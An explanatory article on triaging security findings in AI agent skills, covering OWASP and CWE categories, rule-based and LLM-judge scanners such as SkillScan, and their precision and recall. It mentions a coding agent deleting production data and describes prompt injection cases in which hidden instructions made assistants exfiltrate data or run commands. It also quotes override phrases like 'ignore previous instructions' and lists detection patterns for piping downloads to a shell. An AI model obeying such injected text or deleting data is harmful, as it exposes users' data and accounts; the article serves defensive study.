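# Prompt injection, unsafe command execution and data exposure: how security triage finds them and why people must confirm the findings

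## The three risk categories and the path from evidence to confirmed finding

Security triage means sorting possible security problems into those that need action and those that do not. Organisations that run, publish or study AI systems now do a good deal of it. Companies check the assistants their staff install, public registries check the add-ons people upload, and incident databases sort reports of things that have already gone wrong. Few can have a person read everything, so scanning programs do the first pass, using keyword rules, patterns that match program code and, increasingly, other language models. Each alert from a scanner, together with the evidence that triggered it, is called a finding. Someone or something must then check whether the finding describes a real risk.

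This section covers three kinds of finding. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Unsafe command execution means that an AI system, or code it relies on, runs a command or program that an attacker controls or that nobody properly authorised. Data exposure means that confidential data, including passwords and keys, reaches someone or somewhere it should not. Unsafe command execution and data exposure are old problems in computer security, but prompt injection is newer and has created new ways for both to happen.

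### How an agent reads text and acts on it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces more text. An AI agent combines an LLM with an ordinary program that acts on the model's output. The program assembles one long input, the context, from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant documents. The model responds with text. If the text is a tool request, such as a request to read a file or run a command, the program parses it, checks it against any permission rules, may ask the user to approve it, and carries it out. The program then adds the tool's output to the context and runs the model again. Fixing a software bug can take dozens of these rounds.

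An agent's most powerful tool is usually the shell, the program that runs typed commands. An agent with unrestricted shell access can do nearly anything the user's account allows.

Agents also take instructions from strangers. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. When a request matches the skill, the agent may load the instructions into its context and run the scripts. According to *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026), the skill can then use the agent's permissions to reach files, credentials, network services, shell commands and stored state, subject to user approval and to any sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can access). *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 listings in June 2026 on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

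### Why instructions and data mix

A model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens, including the system prompt, the user's message, web pages and command output. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers label the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority, but this trained tendency can fail on unusual input.

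SQL injection, the older attack in that title, targets databases through SQL, the language used to query them. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for something like a surname, a poorly written program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. The standard cure is the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the value. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the value as an instruction, whatever it contains. Language models have no clean equivalent. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, reports that current guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) acknowledges this. OWASP is a non-profit whose top-ten lists many security programmes use as a baseline.

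MITRE's *CWE-1427* gives a small example of prompt injection. It is the entry for that flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. An imaginary application asks the user for two catalogue numbers, pastes them into a sentence asking a chatbot to explain the difference, and prints the reply. If the user adds a request to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about parrots, the reply contains both the explanation and the poem. MITRE's fix is to accept only input consisting of the letters CWE, a hyphen and some digits, and MITRE rates proper cleaning of user input as highly effective.

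That rating is consistent with the NCSC's position because the application is so narrow. A catalogue number has a fixed form that a program can check. An agent that summarises e-mail, however, has to accept any sentence a person might write, and no pattern reliably separates information from instructions.

In MITRE's example the user supplies the hostile text, which makes the injection direct. A user who does this is usually working against somebody's service. OWASP treats jailbreaking, the attempt to make a model break its safety rules, as a subset of direct injection. An indirect injection arrives in material that the model reads but the user neither wrote nor saw, such as a web page, a file or the result of a tool call. The user is then often the victim, because the agent has access to the user's files and accounts. The attacker may never touch the system.

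### What the official lists define

OWASP maintains two lists that bear on these categories. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, ranked mainly by practitioners' votes and partly by recorded incidents. The second list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, appeared in December 2025. Its project leads, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), set out ten entries and give an example for most of them. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the first list covers models used as components inside an application, and the second covers models that act, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions.

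Prompt injection is first on the LLM list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports a definition that covers input from any user, legitimate or malicious, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A customer can therefore cause a prompt injection by innocently pasting in an old document full of instructions.

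The agentic list classifies risks by their effect. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the list's first entry, ASI01 (agent goal hijack), as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. CWE-1427 is narrower than both because a CWE entry describes a flaw in a product. In this case, the product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's directives. The weakness is in a product that mishandles a hostile web page, not in the page itself. MITRE cautions that an indirect injection may need a different entry, since the root cause may be that the product trusted a source it should not have.

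"Unsafe command execution" is a working label that doesn't appear as an entry on either OWASP list. The nearest entry is ASI05, unexpected code execution, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. On the LLM list, the same event might belong under improper output handling, where an application passes the model's text to another component without checking it, or under excessive agency, where the application gave the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job required. The CWE catalogue has entries for command injection (CWE-77), its operating-system form (CWE-78) and code injection (CWE-94), and a more recent one for products that do not adequately validate a generative model's output (CWE-1426). The broad label is useful in triage because investigators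 often know that a command ran long before they know which of these faults let it run.

Data exposure corresponds most closely to OWASP's sensitive information disclosure, in which a system that includes a language model exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. Such channels include the reply on the screen and, by Respan's account of the 2026 entry, tool call arguments, reasoning traces, logs and the timing of responses. Often there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine describes the typical case as users accidentally entering personal data or credentials, which the system later reveals in other interactions. A neighbouring entry, hidden context exposure, covers leaks of the system prompt and other material that users do not see. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material and to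 keep passwords out of it. The general CWE class for data exposure is CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised actor.

| Working label | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | CWE-1427 |
| Unsafe command execution | LLM10 Improper Output Handling; LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | CWE-77, CWE-78, CWE-94, CWE-1426 |
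| Data exposure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | No entry of its own | CWE-200 |

### Causes and results

The table has an empty place because Sotiropoulos and colleagues treat leaks in the agentic list as the result of other risks. Their example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden, injected prompts caused AI assistants to send data out silently.

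Vulnerability records show the same order. The GCVE database describes a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. When a user opened a malicious repository, the attacker's text could replace the AI's system instructions, and the attacker could then use other chat features to extract data or run arbitrary commands. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, correctly lists a flaw in the coding service Kiro Web under two CWE numbers, one for operating-system command injection and the other for prompt injection. AWS has since fixed the flaw.

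MITRE classifies CWE-1427 as a child of command injection, since a prompt effectively acts as a command to the model. The NCSC notes that people first reported prompt injection as command execution, but it is less comfortable linking the two and considers the underlying issue more fundamental than the classic vulnerabilities.

Injection is usually, but not always, the cause. An agent can run a destructive command through its own error, and a programmer can leave a key in a public file with no model involved. Data exposure can also come first. Invicti points out that a leaked system prompt makes the next injection easier to aim. Even people who know the lists well classify the same event differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted production data, under rogue agents, and the Amazon Q incident under tool misuse. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05*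 counts both as unexpected code execution. So a finding may need more than one label, and incident counts per category depend partly on who classified the incidents.

### From evidence to a confirmed finding

Suppose someone uploads a skill called document-screener, a package that helps an agent check documents from strangers. Its instruction file tells the agent to warn the user about any document that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", and to extract a document's text by running a bundled script from the shell. It also has the script read the skill's own API key, the password that identifies the skill to an online lookup service.

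The pipeline first stores the instruction file, the scripts and the configuration, and records their version and source, because a judgement about one version may be wrong about the next. Exact evidence is hard to get. To check scanner accuracy, Xiong and Zhang began with 61,990 ClawHub listings and kept only the 276 whose latest version matched an archived copy, with every file present and identical. Even an exact copy may not capture everything a skill relies on, since the skill may refer to a web page that can change after the scan.

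In the next step, matching, fixed rules run over the skill's text. A keyword rule matches the quoted phrase in document-screener and raises a prompt injection finding. A code pattern matches the shell call and raises a finding for unsafe command execution. A third rule matches words related to credentials and raises a finding for data exposure. All three rules have worked as intended.

Xiong and Zhang built a detector of this type, with twelve rules for sensitive capabilities such as shell use, network access and credential access. Each rule first checks whether the skill declares the capability in its header. If not, it searches the text for typical wording. Of 153,986 matches, 153,536 came from the text search. Xiong and Zhang treat a match as evidence about the skill's content under a fixed rule, not as evidence of execution, exploitability, vulnerability or intent.

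The pipeline then adds context to each finding. For the first, it adds the sentence around the phrase, which tells the agent to warn the user about the phrase. For the second, it adds the script and whatever the script passes to the shell. For the third, it adds the address the key is sent to. A person, a further set of rules or an LLM judge can then classify each finding, using this context to assign a category and a provisional verdict. An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a finding or an artifact is dangerous.

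The order of these steps affects what a pipeline can catch. Mecca and colleagues describe SkillSieve, a scanner that sends a skill to its language models only if the static rules have flagged it first. This saves money, but if the rules miss a dangerous skill, it never reaches the more capable language models.

Triage generally ranks findings by how bad the result would be and how likely it looks, and reviewers open them in that order. The shell finding would probably rank first for document-screener, since a mistake there could give an attacker control of the whole account.

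Confirmation establishes whether a finding is a real risk, by context, test or human judgement. A careful reading may be enough for the quoted phrase. The shell call needs more work, and a reviewer would want to know whether the name of a stranger's document reaches the shell unchecked, because the shell might then treat part of that name as a command. That would be a real flaw in a non-malicious skill, the kind of flaw Mecca and colleagues call a latent vulnerability. A skill that reads its own key to call its own service is working as intended, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the key is also written to a log or sent to another address.

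Even a confirmed finding holds only under certain conditions. Mecca and colleagues define a finding as a security-relevant risk, not proof that it can be exploited in every deployment, because the outcome depends on the model's guardrails, the agent's permissions, the sandbox and the approval settings. Xiong and Zhang similarly observe that the same skill text can carry different capabilities on different hosts. Most findings may never be confirmed. Mecca and colleagues summarise a study of 98,380 skills in which a scanner flagged 4,287 candidates and the researchers confirmed 157 of them, less than 4%, as malicious.

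The last step is to record the verdict, the evidence, the version of the rule, the reviewer and the reason for the verdict. Dismissed findings should be recorded too, so that reviewers don't have to debate them again after the next scan. The record should also include the edition of any list it cites, because labels can change between editions. Respan warns that LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption in 2026.

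For now, the record for document-screener holds three findings with the status "unconfirmed".

### When a file cannot be examined

A rule can have three outcomes. It matched, it did not match, or the scanner could not examine the item. Xiong and Zhang call these "present", "absent" and "unknown", and they never recode "unknown" as "absent". In their June 2026 data, 851 of the 65,175 skills fell into the unknown group for every capability, because the instruction file was missing, had invalid text encoding or had a malformed header. (Their account is not perfectly tidy. In one place the detector appears to mark a capability unknown whenever no pattern matches, even in a readable file.)

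About 85 per cent of the readable skills matched at least one of the twelve rules, and recording the 851 unreadable skills as clean would lower the share only to about 84 per cent. But anyone who looked up one of those 851 would read that a scanner had checked it and found nothing, when no check took place.

There is also no reason to assume that unreadable items resemble the rest. Elsewhere in the same data, details about files and scripts were missing for 5.12 per cent of the listings that were no longer visible by July, compared with 0.38 per cent of those that remained. Missing data tends to cluster, and it may be more common where something is wrong.

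The third status is also useful later in the pipeline. Xiong and Zhang allow a scanner to return "indeterminate" and a human reviewer to answer "insufficient evidence". For tests of live systems, Respan recommends labelling any category that no test reached as untested, so that it is not mistaken for a success.

### Measuring how often a scanner errs

To measure a scanner, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, a set of labels usually made by people. Xiong and Zhang had two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, label 180 skills independently and without seeing the scanners' output. The two then discussed their disagreements and agreed to flag 69 skills and leave 111 unflagged. The meaning of "flag" has to be fixed in advance. Here it meant that a skill raised a determinate concern that warranted human review. The concern did not have to involve malice, but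 a sensitive capability alone was not enough.

Comparing a scanner with such labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are items that the scanner flagged rightly, and false positives (FP) are harmless items that it flagged. False negatives (FN) are real cases that it missed, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it left alone. From these come three rates:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

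Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly positive items that the scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, which equals one minus specificity. An unexamined file belongs in none of the four counts. Counting it as a true negative lowers the false positive rate and makes the scanner look better than it is.

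Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are truly positive. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them dangerous, a scanner with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag 90 dangerous skills and 495 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 15 per cent. If 2,000 of the skills were dangerous, the same scanner would flag 1,800 dangerous skills and 400 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 82 per cent. A precision figure from a test set rich in attacks will therefore greatly overstate the scanner's precision in a registry where attacks are rare.

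A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on whether results are counted by skill or by injection. Mecca and colleagues point out that a scanner may flag a skill because of an unrelated passage while missing the injection inside it. That result is a true positive when counting skills, but a miss when counting injections.

Two reviewers, or two scanners, can also be compared with each other. Raw agreement flatters them when nearly everything is harmless, because two people who clear almost every item will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

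κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of items on which the two agents agree. E is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the shares each agent flags plus the product of the shares each clears. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 findings and each flags 10, with 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that both clear, so A is 0.90. E is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa does not measure whether the judgments are correct. Two scanners with the same keyword list would both flag document-screener for its quoted phrase, and their agreement would give a reviewer no new reason to believe the alert.

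## A rule-based scanner for agent skills, step by step

The phrase quoted in document-screener, "ignore previous instructions", is on the keyword list of a scanner called SkillScan. Researchers built SkillScan to measure how many public skills are risky. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 31,132 skills that they had collected in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. It flagged 8,126 (26.1 per cent). They also published example rules, the thresholds and an account of the scanner's errors, so readers can follow a skill from the first match to the verdict.

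SkillScan works in three stages. Fixed rules and ready-made text classifiers each screen every skill. An LLM judge then reviews any skill that either has flagged.

### The rules

A program called skill-security-scan uses the rules to search a skill's instruction file and its Python, shell and JavaScript scripts. Some rules are plain keywords, and others are regular expressions, which describe text patterns such as the word "sudo" followed by a space. Liu and colleagues sort the results into prompt injection, data exfiltration (sending data out), privilege escalation (gaining more access than the task needs) and supply chain risks (relying on outside code that may be harmful or may change). The rules also include a group for code injection, which is not one of these four categories.

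| SkillScan group | Simplified pattern | Working label | Harmless content that also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | "ignore previous instructions", "override safety", "bypass security checks" | Prompt injection | A skill that warns about these phrases |
| Data exfiltration | `requests.post` or `requests.put` with a web address | Data exposure | A script that submits a booking for the user |
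| Data exfiltration | `os.environ[...]` | Data exposure | A script that reads its own API key |
| Code injection | `eval(` or `exec(`, which run text as code | Unsafe command execution | A tutorial that advises against both |
| Privilege escalation | `sudo`, or `chmod` with a three- or four-digit code | Unsafe command execution | An installer that adds a system package |
| Supply chain | `curl` or `wget` passing a download straight to a shell | Unsafe command execution | The official installation command of many developer tools |
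| Supply chain | `base64.b64decode` followed by `exec`, or `zlib.decompress` | Unsafe command execution | A script that opens a compressed data file |

The rule in the second row matches either of two Python commands that send data to a website, followed by a web address. It flags a script that makes a restaurant reservation as well as one that uploads the user's passwords, because it doesn't check what the script sends. The rules for instruction text have the same limit. Besides the phrases in the table, they match requests to send something to an outside address and mentions of sensitive locations, such as the folder where a computer keeps its remote-login keys.

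Some category boundaries are arbitrary. If a script reads an Amazon cloud key from an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program), SkillScan counts this as data exfiltration. Reading the same key from a file counts as privilege escalation, although an attacker would gain about as much either way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this was a judgement call and that other choices would change the category totals.

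They tested the rules on skills they had not used to write them. They used 500 skills to decide which patterns to look for, used another 300 to adjust the rules, and held back 200 more for the final test. They deliberately made the rules broad and relied on the later stages to remove false alarms.

### The second screen and the judge

The second screen is LLM-Guard, an open-source library of scanners for text sent to a language model. SkillScan used ten of them, including one for prompt injection, one for passwords and keys, one for invisible characters and one for gibberish, which may be disguised code. Several return a score between 0 and 1 and report a finding when the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.6 for gibberish and for manipulative tone because compressed code and firmly worded documentation kept triggering those two scanners. On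 their calibration skills, this raised precision from 71.2 to 82.8 per cent and lowered recall slightly, from 94.1 to 92.3 per cent.

A skill became a candidate if either screen flagged it, which produced 12,847 candidates. The rules alone flagged 11,575 of these, LLM-Guard alone flagged 1,144, and both flagged 128. Liu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the two tools complement each other. That seems right, but it also means that only one tool had flagged about 99% of the candidates that reached the judge, so the second screen rarely corroborated the first.

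The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. It received the whole skill, including scripts, along with a description of 14 risky patterns, and returned a verdict with supporting evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. SkillScan flagged the skill if the judge confirmed a finding with a confidence of at least 0.6. Overturning a finding from one of the fixed rules required a confidence of at least 0.8.

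Suppose the judge concludes that document-screener quotes the suspicious phrase only to warn about it. With a confidence of 0.85, the finding goes. With a confidence of 0.7 it stays, even though the only stage that has read the sentence in context considers it harmless. The reasoning behind the higher bar is that some matches, such as a download passed straight to a shell, are fairly unambiguous, while a model may miss a subtle attack or accept an innocent-sounding explanation. In the validation sample the higher bar cut the number of real cases that the judge wrongly dismissed by 23 per cent. (The paper leaves one point open. It defines a flagged skill as one with a final "vulnerable" verdict at 0.6 or above, and does not explain how a finding that merely survives a weak objection comes by that verdict.)

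The model writes the confidence score itself, so the score may not behave like a probability. Liu and colleagues classed 1,203 candidates with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 as uncertain, and read 50 of them. They judged 22 to be vulnerable and 19 to be harmless, and the experts disagreed on the other 9. This split is roughly what we would expect if a confidence near one half were a probability. Counting all the uncertain skills as vulnerable would raise the share of flagged skills from 26.1 to almost 30 per cent.

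The verdicts were not fully repeatable either. Three identical runs gave the same verdict on 94.5 per cent of skills, and three differently worded prompts gave the same verdict on 91.0 per cent. The verdict changed at least once for 22 of 200 skills.

### What the judge gains and loses

For the final test, two security researchers labelled the 200 held-back skills and found 63 vulnerable and 137 harmless. The skill counts for the rules alone are approximate because no whole number out of 63 gives exactly the published recall.

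| | Precision | Recall | Vulnerable skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 71.4% | 91.2% | 57 or 58 of 63 | about 23 of 137 |
| Full pipeline | 86.7% | 82.5% | 52 of 63 | 8 of 137 |

The later stages therefore removed about 15 false alarms and lost five or six real cases. Liu and colleagues favour this trade-off for settings where people can review the flagged skills by hand. It arguably makes more sense where nobody can read the alerts, or where so many false alarms arrive that people stop reading them. Where reviewers are available, 15 extra false alarms take some time to read, but a dangerous skill that the judge has dismissed never reaches a reviewer.

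The published margins of about five percentage points either way also understate the uncertainty in these figures. They are the margins for a sample of 200, but recall depends only on the 63 vulnerable skills, and precision only on the 60 flagged ones. With those numbers, the same statistical method gives a range of roughly 71 to 90 per cent for recall and 76 to 93 per cent for precision. Results for the separate categories are based on even fewer skills, and Liu and colleagues rightly advise against comparing them.

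The instruction rules and the language models seem to help find vulnerabilities that older tools miss. In a test on 100 skills, three general code scanners (Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code) found between 58 and 68 per cent of the vulnerable ones and none of the prompt injections, while SkillScan found 82 per cent overall and 78.6 per cent of the prompt injections. Elsewhere, the same paper describes such a comparison as work still to do, so the result deserves some caution.

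### Eleven misses and eight false alarms

Five of the 11 vulnerable skills that SkillScan missed sent data to a web address that the script assembled from fragments, so the scanner had no complete address to match. Four made a harmful request in ordinary language, such as asking the agent to help the user by backing up important configuration files to "our secure cloud storage". The other two downloaded and ran code only under certain conditions.

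The limits of analysing a skill without running it, which Liu and colleagues cite, can't fully explain these misses. The rules alone missed only five or six vulnerable skills, so at least five of the 11 had matched some rule, possibly for something unrelated to the real problem, and then dropped out at the judge's stage. Better patterns would not have prevented those misses, because the skills had already reached the judge.

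Four of the eight false alarms were security tools, two were scripts making routine requests to well-known services such as GitHub, and two were documentation that showed a dangerous command without running it. A reader with the whole file could quickly clear the scripts and the documentation, so it is a little surprising that the judge did not.

Security skills are harder to judge because a skill that tests a company's defences has to read credentials and search for sensitive files. SkillScan flagged 67.4 per cent of the security skills in a sample that the researchers had sorted by purpose. When people reviewed 60 flagged security skills, 68.3 per cent looked like legitimate tools and 31.7 per cent showed signs of a real problem, such as a hidden data transfer or a misleading description. Leaving security skills out of the validation sample raises precision to 90.6 per cent, but a scanner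 that ignored all of them would also miss those with real problems.

### What "vulnerable" covers

Liu and colleagues class 26.1 per cent of skills as "vulnerable", a term they use for three things that SkillScan cannot reliably tell apart: code written to harm the user, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that are merely risky. The figure therefore does not mean that one skill in four is malicious. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8 per cent of the total, matched only low-severity patterns. A typical example is a skill that installs another package without fixing its version, so a later and possibly hostile version could be installed. Another 8.1 per cent of all skills had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2 per cent had high-severity ones.

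Even a "high" rating is far from proof that a skill is malicious. Each pattern has a fixed severity, and any skill that fetches and runs an outside script gets the top rating, whoever wrote the script. The researchers read the 87 skills they considered most dangerous and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. They also report running 25 high-confidence skills in isolated containers, where 18 behaved as predicted, 4 gave no clear result and 3 turned out to be legitimate security tools. In the paper's ethics statement, however, they say they executed no potentially malicious skills, which is hard to reconcile with the container tests.

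*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) also points to carelessness as the main cause. The study compared what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declare with what their code and instructions do. A classifier combining rules with Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 81.1 per cent of 163,754 mismatches to oversight by the developer and 18.9 per cent to hostile intent. Those labels come mostly from a machine, so they are better evidence about the rough proportion than about any one skill.

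### From the test sample to a registry

SkillScan's precision of 86.7 per cent applies to a sample in which 31.5 per cent of skills were vulnerable. For any other base rate b, the precision follows from the recall r and the false positive rate f:

Precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the validation sample, r is 52/63 (0.825) and f is 8/137 (0.058). Applied to 10,000 skills, these rates give the following results.

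| Base rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5% (the sample) | 2,600 | 400 | 86.7% |
| 26.1% | 2,154 | 432 | 83.3% |
| 1% | 83 | 578 | 12.5% |
| 0.5% | 41 | 581 | 6.6% |

Base rates this low are realistic for malicious skills. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer (2026) collected 238,180 skills and checked whether each flagged one was consistent with the software project around it. Only 0.52 per cent remained suspicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), the study of 98,380 skills that Mecca and colleagues summarise, confirmed 0.16 per cent as malicious. Both figures exclude malicious skills that the initial scans missed, so the true rates may be higher.

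The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which is doubtful. The false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms. The data are compatible with a rate from about 3 to 11 per cent, which means a precision between roughly 7 and 22 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent.

By design, the validation sample also had a higher proportion of flagged skills than the marketplaces do, so its harmless skills probably looked more suspicious than average. The prompt injection results suggest this. In the sample, SkillScan wrongly reported prompt injection in three or four of the 163 skills without it, or about 2 per cent. At that rate, it would have reported prompt injection in at least 2 per cent of all marketplace skills, but it did so in only 0.7 per cent. The numbers are small, so chance may have played a part, but the false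 positive rate may well be lower in the marketplaces than in the sample.

Changing the definition of a positive has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The 5.8 per cent false positive rate is based on treating flagged careless skills as correct detections, but someone looking only for malicious skills would count them as false alarms. SkillScan flagged 26.1 per cent of the skills it scanned. If 0.5 per cent of all the scanned skills were malicious and SkillScan caught every one, they would still make up less than 2 per cent of its alerts.

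A scanner can be useful at such base rates if it almost never flags a harmless skill. SkillScan would have to lower its false positive rate from 5.8 to about 0.4 per cent, with no loss of recall, for half of its alerts to be real at a base rate of 0.5 per cent. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner with a false positive rate below 0.4 per cent. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and two researchers who read all 620 confirmed 400 as malicious. The 220 false alarms are about 0.15 per cent of the skills scanned. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scanner missed in that collection.

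### The same problem in other scanners

SkillScan is not unusually prone to false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The first was YARA, a pattern-matching engine popular with malware analysts, which they loaded with public rule collections. The second was OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's tool for finding hidden malicious code in open-source packages. The third was Cisco's Skill Scanner, which is made for agent skills and which they ran with and without Qwen3:8B, a small language model. For the runs without a language model, they counted alerts and used a separate set of 560 skills to choose how many alerts would mark a skill as malicious.

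| Scanner | Flags a skill when | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | it raises 6 or more alerts | 33% (26 of 80) | 28% (17 of 60) |
| YARA | it raises 11 or more alerts | 91% (73 of 80) | 82% (49 of 60) |
| Cisco | it raises any alert | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
| Cisco with Qwen3:8B | its own verdict is "unsafe" | 85% (68 of 80) | 67% (40 of 60) |

If 1 per cent of skills were malicious, about 1.1 per cent of those flagged by YARA would be malicious, so a reviewer would do almost as well picking skills at random. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since 200 of the 300 skills counted as harmless in the full collection came from a curated list that the researchers had not checked for security.

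In the last two rows, Cisco's scanner does worse in both respects with a language model than without one, but the comparison is not fair because the decision rule also changed. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how the scanner works and reports that its language model can add findings or raise their severity but can never remove one. Adding the model under the same decision rule therefore could not have lowered recall. The drop in recall from 73 to 68 must come from the change of rule or from a difference between versions of the scanner.

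The number of alerts was a poor measure of danger. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one, and OSS-Detect-Backdoor also raised more alerts on harmless skills. Big, useful programs contain a lot of code, so the rules have many chances to match.

*Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, an undated comparison of eight scanners on ramimac.me, found that none of the skills the scanners ranked highest was malicious. Each scanner ranked skills by a score that added up its findings, counting a critical finding four times as much as a low-severity one. The top five from each scanner made a list of 40 entries, covering 35 different skills. The page's summary counts 31 "benign true positives", meaning that the scanner correctly detected a pattern with a legitimate purpose, and 9 false positives, although the page's own entries add up to 35 and 5. Twelve of the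 40 entries were tools for detecting attacks, including all five from one scanner. Skill-security-scan, which has the same name as the program behind SkillScan's rules, gave its highest score to a self-improvement skill with 3,255 findings, mostly because of the tools that the skill openly declared.

An AI agent classified the 40 entries in that comparison by reading each skill's instruction file alongside the findings. Nobody reports checking its verdicts, so the entries remain unconfirmed by the standards of triage, and the agent could have missed a harmful script outside the instruction file. The scanners also ran without their optional language models. They were then tested on three skills known to be malicious, but the page's table and notes contradict each other about which scanners detected them. The result for the 40 entries is still a fair warning about ranking by volume, but it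 does not measure any scanner's precision, since the highest scores tend to go to skills full of security-related code.

Rules can also miss malicious skills. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a strict set of regular expressions flagged no harmless skills but caught only 19 per cent of the malicious ones. An LLM judge tested on the same skills caught between 48 and 57 per cent, also with no false alarms.

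### Tests with stronger judges

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3:8B are weak judges by the standards of late 2026. Yang and colleagues used three newer models, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The recall of Cisco's scanner changed greatly.

| Cisco's scanner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| With GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% |
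| With DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% |
| With Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |

The rules alone did far worse here than in the 140-skill test, where they caught 91 per cent. The two tests used different skills and different criteria for flagging them. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as flagged only if a finding had high or critical severity, whereas Truong-Le's team counted any alert. A scanner's published recall figure means little without the criterion used to flag a skill.

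Cisco's language model can only add findings, so using it could only raise the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1 per cent, even the version with Qwen3.6 would have a precision of about 5 per cent. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, is closer in design to SkillScan because its language model can discard findings in a second pass. Its false positive rate fell from 17.3 per cent with rules alone to 7.0 per cent with Qwen3.6, but rose to 22.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, which added more false alarms than it removed. GPT-5.4 also gave SkillSpector its best recall, 94.2 per cent compared with 68.7 per cent with Qwen3.6. So changing the model can shift the balance between recall and false positives without making the scanner better overall.

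The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. Skill-vetter, a written checklist that a coding agent follows, achieved the best overall result when used with Qwen3.6. It caught 93.0 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it flagged 30.8 per cent of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues then added guidance on telling attacks from legitimate behaviour and on not explaining away an attack once found. On 300 new skills, half of them harmless, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9, and its misses fell from 11 to 6. The same guidance made Qwen3.6 slightly worse on another set, where it missed 114 of 154 malicious skills instead of 109.

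Their review of errors supports the suspicion about SkillScan's misses. In 64 to 90 per cent of their misses, the scanners that used a language model had identified the malicious content but then rated it too low or dismissed it. In some of these cases, the judge's output gave the reason that the skill contained no executable code, although the skill's instructions told the user to run a program from elsewhere. Of the false alarms they analysed, 36 per cent concerned access to credentials or local files, often by a skill using its own key to log in to its own service, as document-screener does.

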